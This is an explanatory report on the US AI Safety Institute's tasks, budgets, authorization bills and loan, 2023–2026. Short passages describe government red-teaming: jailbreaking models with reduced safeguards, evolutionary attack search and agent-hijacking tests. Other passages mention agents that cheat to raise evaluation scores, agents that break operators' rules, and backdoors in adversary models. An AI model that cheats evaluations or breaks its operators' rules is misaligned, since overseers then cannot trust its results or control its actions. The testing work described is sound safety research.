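# Budget, staffing and capacity constraints of the US AI Safety Institute

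## The institute's tasks and what they require

The US AI Safety Institute is a small US government office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and writes guidance on how others should test them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory agency that specializes in measurement. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST's announcement of the institute's first agreements with AI companies, traces the institute's work back through more than 120 years of measurement science and standards.

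NIST is not a regulator and cannot license an AI model, order a company to withdraw one or fine anybody. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. NIST's AI tests do not lead to mandatory standards. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, the contract for a separate testing programme, describes that programme's tests as exploratory research and rules out their use for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes".

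The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023, shortly after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The third name followed President Donald Trump's order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

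### How the list of tasks grew

The first tasks were writing tasks. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce a set of guidelines. A timeline by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce itemised them:

- a companion on generative AI to NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk;
- a version of its secure-software framework for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could serve harmful ends as well as useful ones;
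- guidance and benchmarks (standardised tests) for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do;
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model in order to find its weaknesses.

These duties fell to NIST as a whole, and the institute handled some of them. NIST published four drafts in April 2024, according to its *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and released the institute's first draft guidance for developers on the last of the 270 days. In October 2024 the institute asked outsiders for advice on AI models used in chemistry and biology, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By then the institute had a second line of work that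 did not depend on the order's deadlines.

The institute's second line of work was testing AI models. On 29 August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, setting up a framework under which it would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. Testing a model before its release is called pre-deployment testing. The institute also agreed to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

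The memoranda are voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would break no law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute, so nobody has to act on its findings either. In return for taking part, companies receive the institute's results in confidence and can use them to strengthen their safeguards. The agreements also changed the timing of the institute's work, because pre-release tests, unlike written guidance, have to fit the developer's schedule.

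The third set of tasks came with the renaming in June 2025. Lutnick told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to lead unclassified evaluations of them. He also added assessments of adversaries' AI systems, covering their capabilities, their adoption, and the chance that they contain backdoors or other covert behaviour. The institute was to track the state of international competition in AI and represent American interests against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the office's primary role as "more or less the same", with voluntary standards, company agreements and model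 evaluations carried over.

Seven weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 federal actions. NIST (2026), in slides from March of that year, counts more than 25 that name it directly. Other parts of NIST handle some of these, such as a benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes. The institute's tasks include keeping national-security tests up to date, evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, helping to write security standards for AI data centres, and publishing guidelines for other agencies to run their own evaluations.

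In March 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with a new kind of client, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government and runs USAi, a platform on which agencies try out generative AI tools. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), the institute promised measurement frameworks for AI systems in daily operation, methods for evaluating how people use the platform, guidelines for assessment before deployment, and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Testing whether a model does an agency's paperwork reliably requires different experts and test material from testing whether it can help build a weapon, so experience with weapons testing is little preparation for this work.

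The institute's tasks kept growing through the year. In May 2026, it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier ones to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Five developers then had announced agreements. In October, the institute and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November, NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps a would-be attacker.

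In June 2026 Trump assigned one large task to other agencies, ordering a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* names the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security as the scheme's designers, with NIST among those they must consult. The NSA decides which models the scheme covers. Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the order also bars any reading of it that would create mandatory licensing. The institute therefore kept its own agreements and tests, alongside a process that it does not lead.

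### Which tasks came with money

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a given sum in a given period. An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets what may be spent on it, but supplies no money. The documents that gave the institute its tasks are neither appropriations nor authorizations. A president can direct an agency to write guidelines, and a secretary can give it a new mission, but only Congress can provide new funds for the work.

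Congress gives the institute about $10 million a year, but none of the task lists above came with separately announced funding. NIST's announcements of the company agreements in 2024 and 2026 mention no payment in either direction, nor does Smith's account of the GSA memorandum. Transformer counted one addition for 2026, a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It also noted that no statute sets out the institute's responsibilities, so a secretary can add tasks without Congress voting on the cost.

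### One model test, step by step

Suppose the institute wants to know whether an unreleased model would help a novice with dangerous chemistry. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what the person already knows. Testing for it requires money, employees, buildings, computing, leadership, and help from other agencies and outside groups. The institute has to do the work after the developer hands over the model and before its release, so a shortage of any one of these can delay or shrink the test.

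The institute first needs access to a model, which depends on the company's consent and on a director who can negotiate for it. Ordinary customer access is not enough, because public models refuse many dangerous questions and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently give the institute versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement. According to NIST's slides, the agreements also waive the companies' terms of service so that testers may "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safeguards. These terms need to be updated over time, as the renegotiation of the older agreements showed.

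The next step is designing the test, which mainly takes skilled labour. One example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, developed in partnership with the institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private because models learn from widely distributed tests and then score well without being any more capable. The partnership began in February 2025 and this first benchmark appeared about twenty months later, in October 2026, though nothing indicates that the work took all that time.

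Other tests depend more on building software than on writing questions. To study whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent, the institute built an imitation of Google's office programs from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. NIST has to recruit and retain engineers who can do this work. Those it has recently hired or appointed are probationary employees, so they have weaker protection against dismissal than longer-serving federal staff.

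The institute is too small to employ a specialist in every weapon, so it borrows domain experts. It chairs a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members in March 2026 came from the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. For the chemistry test, these experts can judge whether an answer would help a novice make progress or only sounds competent. Government agencies can also lend the institute employees, called detailees, for a limited time. Research organisations such as METR and SecureBio have signed agreements of the kind that give the institute access to private benchmarks. Borrowed staff add little to the institute's salary costs, but their home agencies may want them back.

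The computing power needed depends on the test. Putting 600 questions to a model once takes relatively little. Testing an agent takes more, since each task may involve many steps, and testing a model's resistance to attack takes more still. The institute's automated system for attack testing uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most successful attacks and tries again, so testing one model involves a long series of attempts. The cost to the institute also depends on who supplies the hardware. A developer can run its own unreleased model and give the testers access. Many Chinese models have open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run. The institute can test those without permission, but it must find or rent the hardware.

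The staff must protect the developer's unreleased model and confidential results, which would interest any competitor. They must also protect government secrets, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. Under Lutnick's mission statement, the institute leads unclassified evaluations, but the May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. Classified work needs approved rooms, separate networks and people with security clearances, none of which an office can arrange in the weeks before a model's release.

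Evaluators then have to interpret the results. Scores can mislead because agents sometimes cheat to raise them, a problem on which the institute has published research. Checking only the final answer can also miss serious errors. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, which evaluators will find only if they look at every step. NIST also argues, in guidance listed among its AI updates, that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. All this takes trained employees' time just when the release date is closest.

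The last step is writing several reports. The developer receives confidential findings that it can use to fix its safeguards. Security agencies receive findings relevant to their missions through the TRAINS task force. Any public version has to leave out the company's secrets and anything that would help an attacker. Writing these reports takes more staff time, and publication requires the consent of the evaluators' superiors. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments.

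## Annual appropriations, 2024 to 2027

Congress funds the institute through NIST's research account, formally Scientific and Technical Research and Services, rather than through a separate appropriation. The account also pays for work on quantum physics, fire safety, manufacturing and forensic science. The institute's budget therefore depends each year on how much Congress puts into the account and how NIST divides it.

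### How money reaches the institute

NIST prepares a budget request for its parent, the Commerce Department. Commerce then submits a request to the White House Office of Management and Budget, and the president sends a combined budget to Congress. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of June slides by NIST's budget and policy directors, shows the FY2028 request leaving Commerce before FY2026 ends, at least a year before any of the money could arrive. The institute therefore has to estimate the cost of testing models that no company has yet built. In the same months, NIST was still spending its FY2026 money and waiting for Congress to settle FY2027.

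The president's request is only a proposal. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own bill covering Commerce, the Justice Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and several smaller agencies, and each publishes a report with it. The bill sets the total for a whole account. The institute appears in the report, which suggests sums for individual programmes and gives the agencies instructions. The final bill for FY2026 came to $78.0 billion in discretionary money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*, and the institute's $10 million was about 0.013% of that.

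When the two chambers agree, they pass a single act and publish a joint explanatory statement with it. The act gives NIST one sum for the research account, and the statement sets out how Congress wants NIST to divide it. Bills that would authorize $20 million or $100 million for the institute are separate from this process.

NIST itself makes the final division of its funds. A longstanding provision gives agencies 45 days after enactment to send Congress a spending plan, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). Gates and Szakal's calendar also includes an executive branch review of the plan.

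Congress rarely passes appropriations before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. President Biden signed the FY2024 act in March 2024, and President Trump signed the FY2025 act in March 2025. Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The institute has therefore begun every fiscal year of its existence without a final budget and has had to plan the first four to six months on the previous year's figure.

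### Why "up to $10,000,000" is a ceiling

The FY2026 explanatory statement provides "up to $10,000,000" for the institute, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. This is a maximum, so NIST would comply by giving the institute any amount up to $10 million, including nothing.

In its report for FY2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) gives the institute "up to" a stated sum, which sets a maximum but no minimum. Wildfire research gets the same wording, with "up to" $7.56 million. Other programs get firmer commitments. Quantum science gets "not less than" its 2026 level, and forensic science gets a flat $25 million. For FY2026, the Senate committee had proposed a flat $6 million for the institute. The final agreement allowed up to $10 million instead, so on paper the institute could have received less than the Senate committee proposed.

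The explanatory statement sets a floor of "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI work as a whole, so NIST could reach it by spending almost everything on AI research outside the AI Safety Institute.

The statement also has less legal force than the act because its sums are not normally part of the statute. Agencies follow them largely because the same committees will write their next budget, though some rules in the act reinforce the statement. According to the Senate committee's report, an agency must notify the committee at least 30 days before it moves more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, between programmes, projects or activities. For a $10 million office, both limits are $500,000. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* describes a further limit in the 2026 package, which requires agencies to get congressional approval before cutting more than 5 percent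 of the employees or money supporting a programme.

It is uncertain how far these rules protect the institute. The main table in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists artificial intelligence as a single line. If NIST moved money from the institute to its other AI research, that line's total would stay the same, and it is unclear whether Congress would count the move as a change between programmes.

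NIST seems to have gone slightly over the ceiling. Gates and Szakal give the institute's starting point for the 2027 request as $11.0 million, and NIST's budget submission lists $56.0 million for all its AI work in FY2026. Both figures are $1 million higher than those in the explanatory statement, $10 million and $55 million, so the rest of NIST's AI work gets $45 million either way. NIST most likely added $1 million to the institute from elsewhere in the research account, though the slides don't explain the increase. The annual budget is still about $10 million, but the exact sum depends on whether one uses Congress's ceiling or NIST's own accounts.

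The next table shows the institute's funding at each stage. A dash means that NIST's budget slides and the Senate committee's summary give no separate figure for the institute.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Institute did not yet exist | Institute did not yet exist | Institute did not yet exist | $10 million |
| 2025 | An increase | Overtaken by the continuing resolution | Overtaken by the continuing resolution | 2024 level carried forward |
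| 2026 | — | — | $6 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $28.0 million | Up to $15 million | — | Nothing enacted by late November 2026 |

### Fiscal years 2024 and 2025

The Commerce Department created the institute a month after FY2024 began. The president's request and the first House and Senate bills for that year were already written, so Congress did not provide the institute's first $10 million until the final agreement of March 2024.

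Congress cut NIST's total appropriation to $1.46 billion in FY2024. NIST could not spend all of that on its own work, because members of Congress reserve some of it for named community projects, usually outside the agency. These reservations are called earmarks. According to the earlier *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from March 2026 by Gates and Szakal (2026), earmarks took $222.8 million of the research account in FY2024 and left $857.2 million for NIST's own laboratories and programmes. The institute's $10 million was about 1.2 percent of that $857.2 million, and it reduced the money available to other NIST programmes by the same amount because the total was fixed.

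The following figures, in millions of dollars, come from the March and June slides. "NIST's own research" excludes earmarks, and the total includes construction and aid to manufacturers.

| | NIST's own research | Research earmarks | NIST total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024, enacted | 857.2 | 222.8 | 1,460.0 |
| FY2025, enacted | 857.2 | 0 | 1,156.9 |
| FY2026, request | 707.2 | 0 | 831.9 |
| FY2026, enacted | 843.9 | 405.3 | 1,847.1 |
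| FY2027, request | 729.2 | 0 | 853.9 |
| FY2027, House committee | 725.4 | 274.6 | 1,299.8 |

For FY2025 the Biden administration asked Congress to increase the institute's budget, but Congress never voted on the increase as part of a regular appropriations bill. In March 2025 it passed the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, a continuing resolution that largely kept earlier funding levels through the end of the fiscal year. NIST's total funding fell by about $303 million, or a fifth, entirely because the act left out earmarks. Funding for NIST's own research stayed at $857.2 million, so the institute did not get the requested increase, but the appropriation itself did not reduce its existing funding.

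The institute's FY2025 funding from NIST is harder to establish than its funding in the years before and after. The full-year resolution came without a new explanatory statement, and Congress set no new sum for the institute. The resolution did require agencies to submit spending plans, but the Senate committee complained in July 2025 that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had failed to provide substantive ones. In response, the committee curtailed the three agencies' flexibility to transfer money. The $10 million figure for FY2025 therefore assumes that NIST continued funding the institute at the 2024 level.

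NIST's accounts for that year also suggest that a lack of money was not the only constraint on its research. According to its budget submission, NIST entered FY2025 with $51.2 million in uncommitted research money and ended the year with $81.0 million. In the programme group covering AI, quantum science and biotechnology, it committed $138.6 million against an appropriation of $154.1 million. These totals do not list the institute separately, so they do not show whether it left any of its $10 million unspent. But they suggest that a larger appropriation in 2025 would not have led immediately to more testing.

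### Fiscal year 2026 and the $55 million error

The Trump administration's first full budget request proposed cutting NIST's own research by $150 million, or 17.5 percent, from $857.2 million to $707.2 million. It also proposed ending federal funding for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme that helps smaller manufacturers. The research cut would have threatened the institute even if nobody had singled it out, because NIST would have had to find the $150 million in the account that funds the institute.

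The Senate committee rejected the cut in July 2025 and recommended $1.6 billion for NIST. It recommended $6 million for the institute, 40 percent less than Congress had provided in 2024. The committee encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before their release, and to work towards doing so with companies during FY2026. It told NIST to give priority to capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm". It also wanted secure environments for testing foreign models, and regular unclassified assessments of where AI was heading. The committee provided a separate sum for NIST's basic AI research, equal to the 2024 level. Its report does not explain how it arrived at $6 million for testing.

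The House committee approved its own bill by 34 votes to 28 on 10 September 2025, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Negotiators from both chambers published a common text on 5 January 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. These wide margins matter for the institute's prospects because they show that both parties were willing to override most of the administration's science cuts.

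MeriTalk reported that the agreement provided $55 million for NIST's AI research, "including up to $10 million" to expand the institute, and directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. The $55 million covers all of NIST's AI work, including the institute's share, though it is sometimes given as the institute's own budget. The institute could receive at most 18 percent of the minimum that Congress set for AI at NIST.

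Funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.25 million, even though the agency's total rose 60 percent in a single year, from $1,156.9 million to $1,847.1 million. Earmarks for outside research and construction projects account for $663.2 million of the $690.2 million increase, and another $40.2 million went to repairs and maintenance of NIST's facilities. MeriTalk nevertheless described the agreement as boosting NIST's research in fields including AI.

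The institute's share depends on which of these totals one uses:

- Of NIST's whole appropriation of $1.847 billion, $10 million is 0.54 percent, or about one dollar in 185.
- Of the $843.9 million for NIST's own research, it is 1.2 percent, the same share as in 2024.
- With NIST's figure of $11.0 million for the institute, the shares rise to 0.60 and 1.3 percent.

The institute's funding is most fairly compared with the funding for NIST's own research, since NIST cannot spend an earmark for a university laboratory on model testing. By that measure, the institute's share had hardly changed in two years, although it had considerably more tasks.

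NIST's budget submission shows a large shift inside the research account between FY2025 and FY2026. Funding for AI, quantum science and biotechnology together rose by nearly $50 million, from $154.1 million to $203.4 million, even though the laboratories as a whole lost money. Funding for core metrology, NIST's basic work on measurement and calibration, fell from $388.8 million to $332.0 million. Congress required part of this shift by setting minimum sums, such as the one for AI. The institute's ceiling stayed at $10 million and it received almost none of the added money, which suggests that the size of NIST's research account was not what kept the ceiling there.

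### Fiscal year 2027

By contrast, the administration's next request would increase the institute's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal's slides from June 2026. The money would mostly pay for tasks the institute already had, such as testing commercial AI systems and analysing leading Chinese models, along with assessments of how fast AI is progressing.

The figures in NIST's budget submission match this request closely. AI work across the agency would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, with $0.9 million of the increase covering inflation. The institute's own increase is also $17.0 million, so the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at $45 million. The submission adds 34 positions to the AI line. The $16.1 million of new programme money comes to more than $470,000 per position, so a good part of it was presumably meant for expenses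 other than salaries, such as computing or outside contracts.

The request would cut NIST's own research by $114.7 million. Nearly every research programme would shrink, and only AI would gain money. Quantum science would drop from $90 million to $62 million, biotechnology from $57.4 million to $38 million, and cybersecurity by about $3 million. The institute tests models for biological and cyber risks, so it would grow while NIST spent less on two of the sciences those tests draw on.

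The House committee approved its version on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to fedbudgetguy. The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, well above the request, but the extra money is for earmarks and the manufacturing programme that the president wanted to end. It would provide $725.4 million for NIST's own research, slightly less than the president requested. The institute would get "up to $15,000,000", which is 50% more than its 2026 ceiling and a little over half of what the administration requested.

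The increase is smaller than it appears, because the House committee directs NIST to use part of the $15 million for a new grant programme on AI chip security, including ways to verify a chip's location. Lawmakers are interested in location checks because these could help enforce export controls on chips. The committee's report does not specify how much the programme should receive. If the grants took $5 million, the institute would have $10 million for its existing work, the same as in 2026, and a new programme to run.

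The report also contains a set of new AI tasks for NIST:

- a voluntary framework for the security of AI systems, covering supply chains, the validation of models, data protection, access controls and continuous monitoring, due within 180 days of enactment;
- public guidance on open-source AI models, also due within 180 days, after a process in which outside groups examine risks such as malicious modification and data leakage;
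- material to help small businesses with AI, which NIST would have to review at least every two years;
- voluntary standards based on the chip-security grants, with no deadline.

In milder terms, the committee encourages NIST to keep working on standards for AI agents and urges it to write more guidance for federal agencies that adopt AI. The report names the institute in connection with the security framework but assigns most of the other work to NIST in general, which could give that work to the institute or to another part of the agency.

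The committee set aside no money specifically for these guidance tasks, although in the same report it provided up to $6 million for NIST's work on a neighbouring item, the screening of synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The deadlines are also shorter than the 270 days in Biden's order. If Congress had enacted the House committee's terms on 11 December 2026, NIST would have had until 9 June 2027 to finish both the security framework and the open-source guidance, and it would have had to consult outside groups on each. Employees who spent the spring running those consultations would not have been available to test models.

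A committee report does not bind NIST by itself. House and Senate negotiators can keep, change or drop its instructions when they write the final explanatory statement. They could also keep the tasks and deadlines without raising the institute's ceiling to $15 million.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill and explanatory statement on 12 November 2026, six months after the House committee and six weeks into the fiscal year the bill was meant to fund. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. It includes AI among the fields the money should support but gives no separate sum for the institute. The total is between the request and the House bill, and far below the $1.847 billion of 2026. As the 2026 totals showed, a drop in NIST's overall budget may reveal little about the institute's funding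 if most of the drop is in earmarks.

The Senate bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) is marked as a draft for the committee and its staff "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which members debate and amend a bill. By mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when that meeting would happen, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

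Congress had passed none of its regular appropriations bills for FY2027 when the fiscal year began. Trump had signed a continuing resolution on 2 September that funds the government until 11 December 2026, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites an analysis by the Congressional Research Service. The resolution covers the first 72 days of the fiscal year, or about a fifth of it. At an annual rate of $10 million, the institute gets roughly $2 million for that period, compared with about $5.5 million at the $28 million that the administration requested.

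In late November the two parties had still not agreed on the overall spending totals on which every bill depends. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that the White House had already sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in the next stopgap law. The exceptions it reported concern munitions, a battleship and missile defence. Stopgap laws normally bar agencies from starting new programmes, so while they continue, NIST has neither the larger sum for the institute nor approval for the chip grants.

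## Authorization bills and the Technology Modernization Fund loan

Congress has never passed a law creating the institute, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that it still lacks formal authorization. The Commerce Department set it up using powers NIST already had. Congress has funded it anyway, because an agency can receive money for work within its existing powers.

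### What a statute would change

A statute would mainly make the institute harder to remove. A commerce secretary can rename it or rewrite its mission without Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025, and could close it the same way. If Congress wrote the institute into law, the department would have to maintain it and carry out the listed duties until the law changed or expired. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the lead sponsor of the House bills, argued for this continuity at a hearing in January 2026. He called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

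As an authorization, the statute would supply no money by itself. The institute now has the opposite arrangement, an appropriation without an authorization.

An authorized amount can hinder a larger budget because House rules let members object to appropriations above it, although the House often waives those rules. The main 2026 bill would authorize $20 million a year for the institute, less than the $28.0 million the administration requested for FY2027.

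### The 2024 bills

Obernolte and three colleagues from both parties introduced the first House bill, H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, on 9 September 2024. It would have given the institute a legal basis by establishing a center at NIST to evaluate AI systems and develop voluntary standards. It authorized $10 million for FY2025 only, the same amount the institute had received for FY2024. The bill made the center's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", gave the center no enforcement power and would have expired after six years.

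The House Science Committee approved the bill two days after its introduction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). They risked little by supporting it, since the bill did not require any company to share data and barred regulators from using any data that companies did share.

The American Institute of Physics' record of the bill, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, lists no action after the committee approved it. MeriTalk reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved a Senate counterpart, the Future of AI Innovation Act, by voice vote the same year. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Neither was defeated in a floor vote, so it is hard to tell whether they failed because of opposition or a crowded calendar.

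Obernolte and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, had also sought an additional $10 million for the institute through appropriations, but Congress did not provide it, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

### H.R. 9363 and the $20 million ceiling

Four senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act as *S. 3952* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 26 February 2026. Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later.

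The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up, would authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the institute again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Most of the duties it lists match the institute's current work, including voluntary agreements with developers, classified and unclassified evaluations, and comparisons of American and foreign systems. The bill would expire five years after enactment, so if Trump signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, with most of FY2032 remaining.

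Several provisions would nonetheless strengthen the institute's position. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The director could also publish evaluations, although companies would have to consent before any information they had supplied became public. Publication would be optional, so the reports halted in June 2026 might not resume. The Commerce Department would have to report the institute's budget to Congress every year, which would be useful because NIST's budget submission puts all AI work on a single line.

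At the June meeting, members gave the institute more tasks but did not increase its funding. They adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, and tracking AI systems that do AI research autonomously. Obernolte proposed raising the authorization to $100 million a year. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the institute's responsibilities, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 on technical experts hired under special rules.

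Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule. Two people familiar with the discussions told the publication that bills cannot authorize more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the institute. They said the rule had stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the committee's record lists Obernolte's amendment as offered and withdrawn.

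The ceiling may still explain why he withdrew it. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize the institute in a way that did "not undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte gave a different reason in public, saying it was not yet possible to know how much money the institute needed. The Appropriations Committee had already chosen a lower sum of up to $15 million for FY2027, including money for chip-security grants.

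Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the bill would let the institute do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". That seems a fair description of what an extra $10 million would do, if Congress appropriated it.

### The $100 million proposals

The $100 million figure came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would authorize that amount each year for three years.

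| Proposal | Yearly sum | Fiscal years | Total | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9497 | $10 million | 2025 | $10 million | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 2027 to 2032 | $120 million | Approved in committee, with no known floor vote |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 2027 to 2029 | $300 million | Divided into separate bills, with a combined vote still under discussion |

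The sums are not all for the same work. One section of the draft would move the institute out of NIST, but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit AI developers. The institute does not do this work now, and part of the $100 million would presumably pay for it. Obernolte's amendment would have attached the same sum to the narrower duties in H.R. 9363, so the figure looks more like a rough estimate than a costed plan.

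The draft met opposition over a different provision, which would override state laws on how companies develop AI models. Transformer reported that most Democrats found it too broad. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it. The safety rules for developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. None of the bills the Science Committee had approved had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December.

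In late November he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress convened on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The newspaper gave the institute's funding in the package as $100 million a year, the same as in the June draft. But the partnership behind the package was weakening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte.

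The House had apparently not voted on H.R. 9363 by the start of December, and S. 3952 seems to have made no progress since its introduction. Both bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names chip exports, not the institute, as the AI subject on which the outgoing Congress might act. Democrats will control both chambers from January. That won't necessarily hurt the case for a larger institute, since Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, has said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment.

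### The loan

The institute's one large addition to its appropriations came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help agencies replace outdated technology. In July 2024, the fund awarded the Commerce Department $10 million for the institute (GSA, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024).

Agencies apply to the fund with a specific project. A board of government technology officials chooses among the proposals, and the fund pays in instalments while it monitors the work. The fund's founding law requires a written agreement with repayment terms, normally of no more than five years, so that the repaid money can finance other projects. After Congress added $1 billion in 2021, the board began to accept partial or minimal repayment for some projects, so an award can be a loan or close to a grant.

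It is unclear how much of its award the institute must repay. Transformer calls the money a loan, Stevens called it a "one-time grant", and GSA announced it as an "investment" without giving repayment terms. Lofgren offered and withdrew an amendment to H.R. 9363 that covered "reimbursement of loans", which suggests that the institute owes something, although the committee's summary does not name the lender. If NIST had to repay the full $10 million over five years from the institute's budget, it would pay $2 million a year, a fifth of the institute's usual appropriation.

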